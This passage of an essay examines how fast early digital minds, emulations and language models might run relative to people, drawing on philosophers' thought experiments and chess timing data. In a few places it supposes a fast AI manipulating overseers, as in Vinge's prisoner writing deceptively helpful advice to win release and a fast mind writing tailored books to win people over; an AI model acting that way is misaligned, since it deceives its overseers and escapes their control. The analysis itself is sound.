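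If developers rule out slow speeds, the remaining speeds become more likely. Suppose the possible speeds run from a hundred-thousandth of human speed to a hundred thousand times it, and developers reject anything below a tenth of human speed. The range shrinks from ten orders of magnitude to six, and the chance that the first digital minds start within a factor of two of human speed rises from 6% to 10%.

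The timing of the launch matters more. If developers already know how to make a mind and are waiting only for affordable hardware, the first one to launch will do so soon after it can afford to run a mind at a tolerable speed. It has little reason to wait another ten years for a mind that runs 50 times faster, because a rival could launch first. The first minds would then run at or slightly above the lowest speed that developers will tolerate.

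That lowest speed depends on how people want to use the mind. Researchers who want to talk to it and customers who want it to work alongside their staff would both set the minimum fairly close to human speed, perhaps between a tenth of human speed and full human speed. A start near human speed could therefore be quite likely, and it would result from the limits of human patience rather than coincidence. Developers willing to let a mind work unattended for weeks might accept a far slower one.

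This argument fails if the hardware is ready long before anyone knows how to make a digital mind, or if making one takes so much computing power that the developer already owns a much faster machine than it needs to run the finished mind.

### The training-time argument

Two participants in an online debate about how suddenly AI would overtake people disagreed over that second possibility. One expected the first human-level AI to run at about human speed on a machine costing at least $10 million, then to get faster as hardware improved. He thought that developers would know the algorithms well in advance and race to build hardware fast enough to run them, and that the resulting upheaval would take years rather than weeks.

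The other replied that such an AI would already be faster than a person because of the time it spent learning. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to buy its computer. An early purchase gives the computer more time to work, but a late one gets a better computer. If performance per dollar doubles every 18 months, the best time to buy is about two years before the deadline. An AI that needs 20 subjective years of training would have to complete them in those two years:

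20 subjective years ÷ 2 calendar years = 10 times human speed

The method also works with Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% per year. The table shows the total work done by the deadline, in years of work by a computer bought at the deadline for the same price.

| Years between purchase and deadline | Total work done |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.19 |

The best time is then two and a half years ahead, which implies eight times human speed instead of ten. The argument therefore doesn't depend much on the exact rate of progress.

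The speed estimate depends more on the assumed 20 years of training. The first participant objected that people spend much of their youth asleep or watching television, and that a three-year-old is already impressive. Leaving out eight hours of sleep a night would reduce the 20 years to about 13, and the required speed to less than seven times human speed. Three years of training in two calendar years would require only 1.5 times human speed. The participants also disagreed by a factor of a hundred about how much computing a brain needs, a difference equal to more than a decade of hardware progress.

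The second participant went further, suggesting that if developers had to try 100 variations and keep the best, the finished AI could run at a thousand times human speed. This step is much weaker, because a developer would probably train the variations side by side, each on a hundredth of the hardware. The developer could then immediately run 100 copies of the best one at ten times human speed, but could run a single copy at a thousand times human speed only if its work could be split efficiently across all the hardware.

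The same problem affects the basic argument when training is parallel. Ma and Patterson note that training is like reading a prompt, because a language model can process all the tokens of a text together when they already exist. The model can take in more text in a few months than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it still writes its answers one token at a time. We can therefore infer little about how fast today's models think from how long they were trained. The argument applies better to a mind that has to learn by acting and seeing the results. It doesn't apply to an emulation of an adult, because the adult has already grown up.

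### When hardware waits for software

If hardware is ready before the algorithms, each year of waiting makes the eventual mind cheaper to run. If computing per dollar grows 49% per year, the same money buys about 7 times as much computing after five years, 54 times as much after ten and 2,900 times as much after twenty. A developer who found the right algorithm after a ten-year wait could start with one mind at 54 times human speed if its computation could be split well across processors, or with 54 minds at human speed if it couldn't be split at all.

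In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second. If progress continued at the same rate, he thought, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and home computers costing $1,000 would follow by 2030. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy put the first milestone at 2008, and no human-level AI followed. The second has arguably arrived early as well. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 bought a share of one that could do almost 40 trillion low-precision operations per second. By Moravec's estimate, hardware has been fast enough for most of two decades, and the software has been missing. If the higher estimates of what a brain does are right, hardware became fast enough much more recently or still isn't.

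The commenters disagreed about how long such waits tend to last. Gwern thought that research depends on cheap computing, because people can't develop an algorithm properly until they can afford to run it. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, argued that growth in hardware had contributed more to AI progress than growth in human research effort, and that new algorithms often work poorly on old machines. If they are right, software follows hardware fairly closely and the first minds won't start with an enormous surplus of speed. Kosoy objected that some old methods could never match new ones on any plausible amount of hardware. She asked whether a 1960s-style chatbot could compete with GPT-3 at any size.

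In computer chess, whether hardware or software mattered more depends on the measure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, cited tests that compared old and new chess programs on old and new hardware. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore did more to reduce the cost of winning in 1995, but no affordable amount of it could have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so software mattered more for reaching that standard.

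The fiftyfold saving may be the more useful number for the starting speed. A developer who finds an algorithm that much better for an existing mind can make it 50 times faster overnight, or run 50 times as many copies. Even if digital minds begin at human speed, they might run at that speed only very briefly.

### What an emulation would cost

Estimates from 2026 put the first human emulations close to human speed, at a very high price. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, costing $20,000 to $80,000 per hour. The central case is 20,000 chips rented at $2 per hour each. At human speed, that would be about 200 times the cost of a skilled worker paid $200 an hour. At five times human speed, the highest speed described as practical in the post, the emulation would still cost 40 times as much as the worker for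 the same amount of thinking.

Memory determines how many chips a brain emulation needs. Storing the current state of all the brain's connections, including what the emulation has learned, takes a few million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs tens of thousands of them. About 5,000 would be enough to do the arithmetic at the speed of a biological brain, so an emulation with enough memory can run somewhat faster than that.

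Each of the 20,000 chips would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need 11 microseconds to update them. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so at five times human speed the chips would have 20 microseconds per step, leaving 9 for spikes and messages. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds per step, less than the neuron updates take.

The forecast of one to five times human speed therefore comes from the ratio of arithmetic to memory in a chip of the early 2020s. Between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, arithmetic grew 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so this ratio rose 79-fold in about 20 years. If arithmetic keeps growing faster than memory, a later emulation that fills its memory will have more arithmetic to spare. Even so, message delays would probably keep an emulation on this kind of machine below a hundred times human speed, because at that speed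 a step would last only about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. Schons suggests that, if work on smaller brains succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He warns that the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Scanning the brain and learning how its cells change over time will take much longer than building a large enough computer.

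If computation per dollar grew at 49% per year until 2048, an hour of emulation that costs $40,000 today would cost about $6. But memory determines the price of an emulation, and high-bandwidth memory became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory fell to 54% of its 2022 price by 2025. If an emulation could use ordinary memory, and that trend continued for 22 years, an hour would cost about $430. Both calculations extrapolate a few years of data over two decades, and Ma and Patterson report that all memory prices surged in 2026. Still, the calculations suggest that early emulations might cost anywhere from far less than a human worker to somewhat more, and that network delays might limit their speed as much as money does.

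According to the 2026 post, AI built without copying a brain will probably arrive before brain emulations and do the same work with far less hardware. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. If that forecast is right, the first human-level digital minds will be AI systems, and the speed of emulations will be a poor guide to how fast those first minds run.

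### How language models arrived

Language models are the only digital minds, or near-minds, available to test these arguments. The highest-scoring model of November 2026 writes 16 to 77 times as fast as a person types or speaks. That is outside the factor-of-two window but within a factor of a hundred, a range to which the even spread gave a 40% chance. The speed of language models is therefore only weak evidence that something draws digital minds towards human speed.

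The change in their speed is more informative. At Epoch AI's rates, computation per dollar roughly tripled between early 2024 and November 2026, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about twelvefold, but the speed of the leading models only doubled. Developers evidently used most of the new hardware for larger models, longer reasoning and more customers. This fits the idea that they build the most capable mind they can run at a speed people will tolerate, then use better hardware to make it more capable instead of much faster.

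If developers keep making that choice, the first AI to match people at everything may also start within a factor of a hundred of human speed. It could be slower on hard problems, which now take the best models many minutes of reasoning. But developers can quickly choose more speed, since a smaller model or a more expensive service can already write more than a thousand tokens per second. Ma and Patterson also describe "diffusion" models, which produce a whole block of output at once and then refine it over several passes. These need more arithmetic but don't fetch the parameters for every token, so they would benefit from growth in arithmetic speed, the fastest-growing hardware trend. If such models became standard, speeds could rise well above the present range within a few years.

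## Thought experiments about very fast and very slow minds

Nobody has yet run the same human-like mind at very different speeds, so philosophers and others have imagined what would happen. In their thought experiments, they change the mind's speed and keep as much else as possible the same. If speed alone could turn one kind of mind into another, human speed might be near the point where this happens.

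### Turning down the speed

In *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), the philosopher Peter Suber asked whether a mind could exist at any baud rate, meaning the speed at which the parts of a brain, a computer or a society exchange information. He assumed that a mind depends only on the brain, its inputs and its life support. One could then reproduce the brain's exchange of signals in another medium, such as people carrying marbles from pail to pail, even if the pails were light years apart and the people walked between them.

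A marble moving at walking pace takes about 216 million years to cross one light year. If the brain performs a hundred steps of thought in a second, the marble mind would need over 21 billion years to perform the same steps, which is longer than the universe has existed.

The marbles might leave out something essential, so Suber also imagined a knob that slows all the electrical and chemical activity in an ordinary brain. As someone turns it down, the mind might cut out suddenly or dim gradually. In a note from 2000, Suber added that the mind might stay just as sharp and only become slower. If it did cut out, the critical rate would have to be either a new constant of nature or a result of something physical, such as the distance between the parts. Suber didn't propose a value. A single critical rate would be hard to find in a brain where some cells fire every few seconds and others hundreds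 of times per second.

Suber compared the mind to a balloon, which shrinks when its air cools and the molecules inside slow down. This seems to support dimming, but it depends on a mismatch between inside and outside, since the balloon shrinks because the air outside still pushes as hard as before. He also compared the mind to a book, whose words describe the same world at any reading speed. Someone who read one word per year would lose track of it, but perhaps only because human brains are used to a faster pace.

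He then asked why people never notice the tiny gaps between their own neural signals. A mind made of signals may be unable to notice them, just as a finger can't feel the spaces inside its own atoms. Suppose an operator switches an intelligent machine off and on at regular intervals. If it always resumes in exactly the state it stopped in, it has no memory of the gaps, whether they last a millisecond or a century. It can discover them only from something outside, such as a clock. People know they have slept partly because they wake in a different state.

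Digital brain simulations already have such gaps between their steps. However, the argument covers only what a mind could notice or report. Someone who thinks experience depends on the pace of the physical activity itself could still hold that a slowed mind feels less, even if it says all the same things, and no test of its reports could settle the question.

Suber also considered a rate of zero. It differs from every other rate, because a mind running at any speed above zero eventually goes through the same sequence of states, whereas a stopped mind never leaves the state it is in. So even if speed doesn't matter, it doesn't follow that a program on a disk in a drawer has as good a claim to be a mind as one that is running. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, had already pointed out that a program on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2.

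### Why slow minds are hard to believe in

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The man understands none of the messages, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A man with rule books works far more slowly than a brain. Suber suspected that this slowness makes the room seem less intelligent than it should, and thought it accounts for much of the argument's appeal.

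*The Chinese Room Argument*, an encyclopedia article, describes a version closer to brain emulation, in which the man operates valves in a system of water pipes that copies the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese. But by Cannell's estimate, a brain performs about 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, so a man who turned one valve per second would take over three million years to reproduce one second of the speaker's thought. A visitor who watched for an afternoon would see less than a billionth of a second of that thought, which is a poor basis for judging whether anything there understands Chinese.

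The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle with a parallel story about a dark room. A man waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. His magnet does produce such waves, but he waves it only a few times per second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times per second.

The story is a good reason not to trust first impressions of slow systems, but it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant, because the room really is dark. Slow waves are the same kind of thing as visible light, but their frequency is too low for human eyes to detect. A slow mind might likewise think without anyone being able to tell.

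Searle would deny that even a fast computer understands, because his argument is about what programs are, not how fast they run. It therefore doesn't support a minimum speed for minds.

### Keeping pace with the world

Dennett was also answering Searle, two years before Suber's essay. He argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time can't look after itself. He imagined two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other and perhaps built from beer cans and string. Only the fast machine can steer a body through the world, and for that reason Dennett thought we might call it "literally a mind".

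At a millionth of human speed, a reaction that takes a person a fifth of a second would take more than two days. But Dennett did not think anything mysterious happens at a critical speed. An intelligence could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing if the events that matter slowed down equally, and it would be helpless only if it had to live in our world.

Suber accepted this and distinguished an internal rate, which might be needed to produce a mind at all, from an external rate, which a creature needs to survive in its surroundings. Dennett's argument sets a minimum only for the external rate. If there is no internal minimum, Suber concluded, the marbles and pails could be intelligent, and in principle many natural systems that exchange signals could be too. He didn't expect to find many intelligent ones, because hardly any possible patterns of exchange would amount to intelligence.

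A system can therefore be a mind without being a useful one. Dennett mentions a suggestion that the brains of some patients with Parkinson's disease work normally but very slowly. He notes that the condition is equally disabling whether or not this is true. It still matters to the patient's family whether the patient will answer a question late or not at all.

Dennett's use of the word "mind" has the awkward result that the same machine would be a mind in a slow world but not in a fast one, with no change inside it. Dennett judges minds by what they can do, so he might accept this, but it is simpler to say that the fast and slow machines are both minds and only the fast one can cope in our world. Either way, the lowest useful speed depends on the surroundings, as Salamon's remark about responding to events implied.

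Dennett also speculated that digital computers might never run the right program fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. A single H100 chip now does about 10¹⁵ per second, by Erdil's figures. Dennett's guess could still be right if molecules inside each neuron do much of the brain's computing, because a chip would then have to model every molecule and still keep up with the brain. But another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that signals spread too slowly through a cell for it to exploit the speed of its molecules. Dennett called this line of argument inconclusive at best.

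Relative speed might also determine where one mind ends and another begins. Suber recalls a casual remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that a neuron communicates quickly with its own brain and slowly, through speech and behaviour, with other brains. An optic nerve can carry about 100 million bits per second, while speech carries about 39 bits per second. If Hofstadter is right, faster links between brains could merge two selves into one.

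If both minds and the link between them ran a thousand times faster, the ratio would stay the same, so this idea doesn't single out any absolute speed either. Connections within a brain also differ from connections between brains in more than speed. Suber points out that a neuron can reach particular neurons in its own brain but can affect someone else's brain only in a general way.

### A dog at high speed

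In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

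He used the example to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" involves more than greater speed. He admitted it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but thought the difference would be profound.

Even a human-level mind could be powerful if it ran fast enough. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend five years composing advice that seemed helpful but also led to release, and the masters would have less than three minutes to prepare for it. The prisoner's advantage comes from the difference in speed, so it would disappear if the masters thought just as fast.

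Vinge also expected a mind that was merely fast to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but gave no reason. At a million times human speed, three weeks contain more than 57,000 years of thought. If minds become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, as Hanson supposes, burnout at that speed would come within hours. In either case, burnout would limit how much a human-like mind can experience rather than how fast it can run.

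Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence resembles Vinge's. *Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom illustrates quality by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. He adds a third form, collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together. The summary compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking better cakes and baking more cakes.

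Writers differ on whether a mind of high quality also has to be fast. According to the summary, Bostrom doesn't require such a mind to be faster or better than people at the things people can do. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind. This definition excludes a mind that has the same brilliant ideas at a thousandth of human speed. The speed requirement makes sense for a mind that has to be useful to people, but it doesn't concern how the mind thinks.

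### Deutsch's claim that only speed and memory differ

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) rejects the idea that minds could be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of insects. His argument has one part about hardware and another about software.

The hardware part of Deutsch's argument starts from the premise that all thinking is computation. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that brains are universal in this sense, so they can differ from other thinking machines only in speed and memory, and that technology can supply more of both.

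For the software part, Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks any entity capable of understanding must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. He also thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that no higher version exists.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch applying this idea in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered that people can make up for any lack of speed or memory with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. He argued that if some truth remained out of reach even then, the world would not be explicable, and believing in such truths would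 amount to believing in the supernatural.

#### Where they disagree

Deutsch and Vinge both think that an animal such as the dog needs a different program, and that extra time is no substitute. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, but only after someone had made intricate changes to its neurons, much like Vinge's clever rewiring. He thought this would be highly immoral because it would put a person into deficient hardware.

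Vinge expects a step above human thought as large as the step from dog to human, while Deutsch says there can't be one. A clear test would be to find an idea that a superintelligence understood but no person could, even with unlimited time, memory and patient teaching. Nobody has found one, and it is unclear how anyone would recognise it.

Bostrom's position is harder to classify, because he defines quality superintelligence by tasks that people can't do in practice, while Deutsch's claim is about what people can do in principle. Working by hand at one operation per second, a person would need about 32 million years to do the 10¹⁵ operations that an H100 can do in a second. A person running a million times faster could finish in 32 years, so the task would become possible in practice without any change in how the person thinks.

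Bostrom expects each form of superintelligence to be able to produce the others, so a fast human-like mind could get the results of a better mind by building one. Deutsch thinks the fast mind would not need to, because it could come to understand everything itself.

#### Objections to Deutsch

One reader of the forum post objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that a finite memory limits which theories a mind can hold, so minds with different amounts of memory can differ in kind. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it.

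Others distinguished computing an answer from understanding it. A kindergartner could learn to carry out every step of an advanced proof without knowing what the steps were for. Universal computation therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, though one participant noted that Deutsch treats the two separately. If a person needs notes and a computer to hold a theory, the understanding might also belong to the whole system rather than to the brain. The participant who raised this accepted that a brain with gradually added hardware could come to understand anything. That is close to Deutsch's own view, and the dispute is then whether the enlarged mind is still the same kind of mind.

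Patel doubted that engineers could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. He also asked how every person could be a universal explainer when between a fifth and a quarter of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. Deutsch attributed the low scores to culture and interests, which he counts as software. His answer defends the theory but makes it hard to test, because any failure to understand can be attributed to a lack of the right background or enough desire to learn.

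Deutsch's argument about hardware rests on a well-established result about computers, but his argument about explanation is a bold, unproven conjecture. Neither Deutsch nor Vinge thinks that speed alone could create a new kind of mind. Deutsch says there is no new kind to create, and Vinge says it would take a different design.

His account of prehistory also gives reason to doubt that thinking time is enough for progress. He argues that early humans could already think, yet made hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. A mind at a million times human speed would do 300,000 years of thinking in less than four months, but in a culture like that it might make very little progress.

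Deutsch also calls it a fallacy to fear AI because of its faster hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. His argument depends on when that happens. Computers already help people think, but a person still reads only a few words per second, and no one can yet move a brain onto a chip. Until someone can, digital minds could be much faster than people whose thinking is no different in kind.

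### Life at a million times human speed

A thought experiment posted online in the early 2010s describes what a very fast mind would experience. The writer imagined an artificial brain that could run a million times faster than a human one. It is built from 100 trillion memristors, which are electronic components that behave somewhat like synapses. Its designers give it a humanlike childhood in a virtual world. It then learns the truth and discovers that it can run at full speed.

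The table shows how the outside world would seem at several speeds.

| Speedup factor | One outside second lasts | Light seems to travel at | A 2 GHz processor seems to run at | A five-second sentence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 300,000 km/s | 2 GHz | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 3,000 km/s | 20 MHz | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 30 km/s | 200 kHz | 14 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 300 m/s | 2 kHz | 58 days |
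| 10,000,000 | 116 days | 30 m/s | 200 Hz | 1.6 years |

To a mind running at a million times human speed, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound does for us. A comment in the original discussion gives 300 centimetres per second, which is a hundred times too low. At ten million times human speed, Bostrom's 2 GHz processor would seem to tick 200 times per second, the same as the peak firing rate he gives for a neuron.

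Ordinary computers would be the mind's most immediate problem. A program that takes half a minute to compile would seem to the mind to take a year. Smooth graphics need about 60 images per second for a person, but the fast mind would need 60 million. The writer therefore put the mind in a dark, empty room with a text terminal. The mind would gain little from spreading copies of itself across the internet, because they would run on ordinary hardware and think no faster than people.

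To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a connection that carries a gigabyte per second would seem to carry a kilobyte per second, which is still enough to download a book in what feels like less than an hour. Delay would be a worse problem. If a distant computer took a twentieth of a second to reply, the wait would feel like almost 14 hours, so the mind would do better to fetch a whole library at once than to look things up one at a time.

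The writer suggested that such a mind could still become powerful by writing. At one book per subjective year, it would finish a book every half-minute of outside time, or about a million a year. It could use them to win over people everywhere, with a message designed for each person.

But its readers would still read at human speed, about 5.6 to 9 words per second, so a 100,000-word book would take them between three and five hours. The fast author would wait roughly 350 to 570 subjective years for the first reader to finish, and would write hundreds more books before learning whether the first one worked. Very fast thought helps much more with problems a mind can solve alone than with changing other people's minds.

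#### Isolation and madness

Critics of the thought experiment believed that a human-like mind in this position would go mad. It would wait a month for somebody to finish a sentence, and it would experience a decade without contact in under six minutes of ordinary time. One critic compared this to solitary confinement, which many people regard as a form of torture.

Defenders replied that the mind could change its speed. It could run at human speed for a conversation, at a thousand times human speed in a simple virtual world, and at a million times only for work it could do alone. After saying something, it could slow down until the other person had replied. If it depended on someone else's software, it could copy the program, spend subjective months improving it, and send the owners a single message about the result.

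A more direct remedy would be to build two or three such minds and let them talk to one another at full speed. The critic accepted that a society of fast minds might work, but thought its members would have little interest in people who seemed to them to take weeks to say anything.

The replies answer most of the objection. A person at normal speed would suffer the same harm in a sealed cell, and a fast mind with equally fast friends would not, so the cause is isolation, not speed. The harm would still be real, since years alone can change a person, and a fast mind could go through those years before its operators noticed anything wrong. Speed would then change the mind indirectly, through its experiences.

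### A year in a day

Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a different way to gain time. In the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, two people can enter a chamber in which a year passes for every day outside, a speedup of 365 times. The people who go in are ordinary, so any limit on what they achieve must come from their circumstances.

Gwern found surprisingly few good uses for the chamber. Nobody inside can leave, send a message or receive supplies until the year is over. Researchers would need to bring every book, chemical and spare part, and a failed hard drive could ruin the year. They would have no outside colleagues to point out mistakes. They would age normally, so someone who used the chamber to earn a dozen doctorates in a few weeks would come out middle-aged. Spending the same years in the ordinary world would be more pleasant.

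The chamber would mainly help people racing against others. A software company might send in its programmers to fix a year's worth of bugs overnight, or an investment fund might pay for a year's research before the markets reopened. The company would still have to test the new software in the real world and deliver it to customers. The chamber would hardly help with calculations that can run in parallel, since 365 ordinary computers can do a year's work in a day.

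An emulation running at the same speed would avoid most of these problems. It could send messages and look things up, and work on other tasks while it waited for replies. It would use outside power stations and factories, and could run at normal speed whenever extra speed didn't help. It would not age, so earning a dozen doctorates would not use up its best years. Gwern suspects that people who see little value in faster minds are picturing someone shut in the chamber.

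The chamber is better in one respect, because it speeds up everything inside it, while running an emulation faster speeds up only its thoughts. The chamber could mature wine, show in about 27 years whether a clock will last for 10,000, or let scientists follow monkeys through old age in a few weeks. A biologist in the chamber could bring animals and watch them grow, but an emulated biologist would have to wait 365 times as long, in subjective time, for cells to grow in an outside laboratory.

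### People in slow motion

Another thought experiment uses a slow-motion video of people as a train comes to a stop, in which the people hardly seem to move. The presenter, who has argued for about 12 years that AI could cause human extinction, asks listeners to imagine machines that think ten million times faster than people and would see us much as we see plants or rocks. About 30 people have heard the argument, and about half of them saw the video. The presenter reports that the viewers spent considerably more time thinking of ways things could go wrong. This was an informal comparison of two small groups, so it is weak evidence even about whether the video persuades people.

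The presenter said the video was slowed about a hundredfold. One reader worked out a lower figure from the camera's 1,300 frames per second and the video's 50:

1,300 ÷ 50 = 26

The video lasts two minutes, so at that rate the train took about 4.6 seconds to stop, which is more plausible than the 1.2 seconds that a hundredfold slowdown implies. If so, people look almost like statues to an observer only 26 times faster than they are. To that observer, someone speaking at an ordinary pace would say one word every ten seconds.

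Other readers objected that a fast mind would still have to wait for machinery and people. Moving a drone a hundred times as fast, for instance, would take at least 10,000 times the energy. One reader pointed out that the mind could use the waiting time to talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention. That would be an advantage over any human negotiator, but the advantage would still depend on how slowly people reply.

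The comparison with plants is also misleading because the people in the video are thinking and talking as usual, and look inert only because of the playback speed. A fast mind could record them and speed up the film enough to see them chatting, waving and looking for their luggage. Speeding up a film of a plant shows movement, such as leaves turning towards the light, but no conversation.

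## Tests of what extra thinking time achieves

Experiments can test part of the disagreement between Vinge and Deutsch, because a faster mind has more time to think before a deadline. A mind running at ten times human speed, for example, fits ten hours of thinking into a one-hour exam. Researchers can't speed up a person, but they can give a person or a program ten times as long and see how much the result improves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that carry out tasks on their own, similarly notes that the faster a model produces tokens, the more reasoning it can do in the same amount of time.

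If performance keeps rising with thinking time, a fast mind can match a better one by thinking for longer. If performance levels off, extra speed beyond that point only produces the same answer sooner.

### Chess programs

Chess is the best-studied case because players use clocks and have a common scale of skill, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, puts a bright beginner at 1000, a master at 2200 and a world champion at about 2800.

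rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports what happened in 2021 when 11 programs each played against a copy of themselves that had twice as long to think. The table shows how many rating points the extra time was worth for five of them, and the average for all 11.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
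| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Average of all 11 | | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |

Each doubling usually adds less than the one before, and the strongest programs gain least. Part of the reason is that two chess players who rarely make a losing mistake will mostly draw, whichever of them has more time. Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games against the copy with two seconds per move, and 89% when the times were 8 and 16 seconds. A contributor to the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most* (2026) added that a program changes its chosen move less often as a search goes on, so each extra second is less likely to improve it.

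Over a wide enough range, though, speed alone can make an enormous difference. In an experiment with Houdini 3, a chess program from about 2013, the tester limited how many positions it could examine before each move. If its rating at about 4 million positions was 3200, as seems likely, then its rating at 2,000 positions was about 1280. Eleven doublings of its search alone took the program from weak amateur to far stronger than the world champion. The first doubling added 303 points and the last added 79.

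Kai, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, proposed a rule of thumb for how the gains shrink, using the program Komodo 5:

points gained by doubling = 107 × (seconds per move)^(−0.20)

By this rule, each doubling is worth about 87% of the previous one, so the gains add up to a finite total. Starting from one second per move, they come to roughly the following:

| Speedup | Total points gained |
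|---|---|
| 10 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 620 |
| 1,000,000 | 770 |
| unlimited | 820 |

The first thousandfold speedup gives three quarters of all the points that extra time can add, and the second gives only 150 more. Kai called the limit speculation, since it extends the rule far beyond any game anyone has played. Chess is also unusual in that a program with unlimited time would be guaranteed to play perfectly, because it could examine every possible continuation.

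A better program can make up for having much less time to think. According to *Useful data*, a page of test results for Stockfish, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well when version 17 had 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. When version 17 had a minute, version 14 needed about 16 times as long. Speed could still make up for the older program's weaknesses, but the speedup required grew as both programs thought for longer.

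The same page compares one fast mind with several slower ones working together. Giving an earlier version of Stockfish eight times as long added 218 points, while giving it eight processors for the original time added 179. Parallel hardware therefore gave about 82% of the gain from speed, at least for a task that divides as easily as a chess search.

### Chess players

Human chess comes closest to a test of a sped-up person. Regan used a chess program to judge the quality of people's moves and converted the result into a rating. Move quality was 240 points lower in rapid games (25 minutes) and 575 points lower in blitz (5 minutes) than in standard games (150 minutes per player for 60 moves). Both figures could be off by about 25 points.

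Going from 5 minutes to 25 (2.3 doublings) gains people 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from 25 minutes to 150 (2.6 doublings) gains them 240 points, or about 93 per doubling. So people also get less from each further doubling. Their gains are similar to those of the programs rated 2600 to 2900 in the 2021 matches, although the programs thought for seconds instead of minutes.

An emulated chess player running at ten times human speed would have the equivalent of 50 minutes to think in a five-minute game. On these figures, it would play about 430 rating points better than the original player and score about 92% against them. This large advantage would make a good club player a strong one, but not a world champion.

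Within a single game, people play worst on the moves they think about longest. Regan looked at players rated 2000 to 2200 at a world championship for senior teams. When they spent 10 seconds or less on a move, they played like someone rated 3235, and when they spent 10 to 15 minutes, like someone rated 1235. Children under eight showed the same pattern. Players answer easy positions at once and get stuck on hard ones, so time spent is mostly a sign of difficulty, and the long thinking didn't cause the bad moves. When the same players had three minutes or less left on the clock, which is closer to a fair test of time pressure, their level fell from about 2175 to about 1540.

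*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found the same link between longer thinking and blunders in games from an online chess server. It also found that a small increase in a position's difficulty affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available. Extra time gave stronger players a greater relative benefit, but among the programs the strongest gained least, possibly because the best programs already play almost perfectly and even very good people do not. If so, how much a mind gains from speed depends on what it already knows how to do with the extra time.

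### Language models given more reasoning

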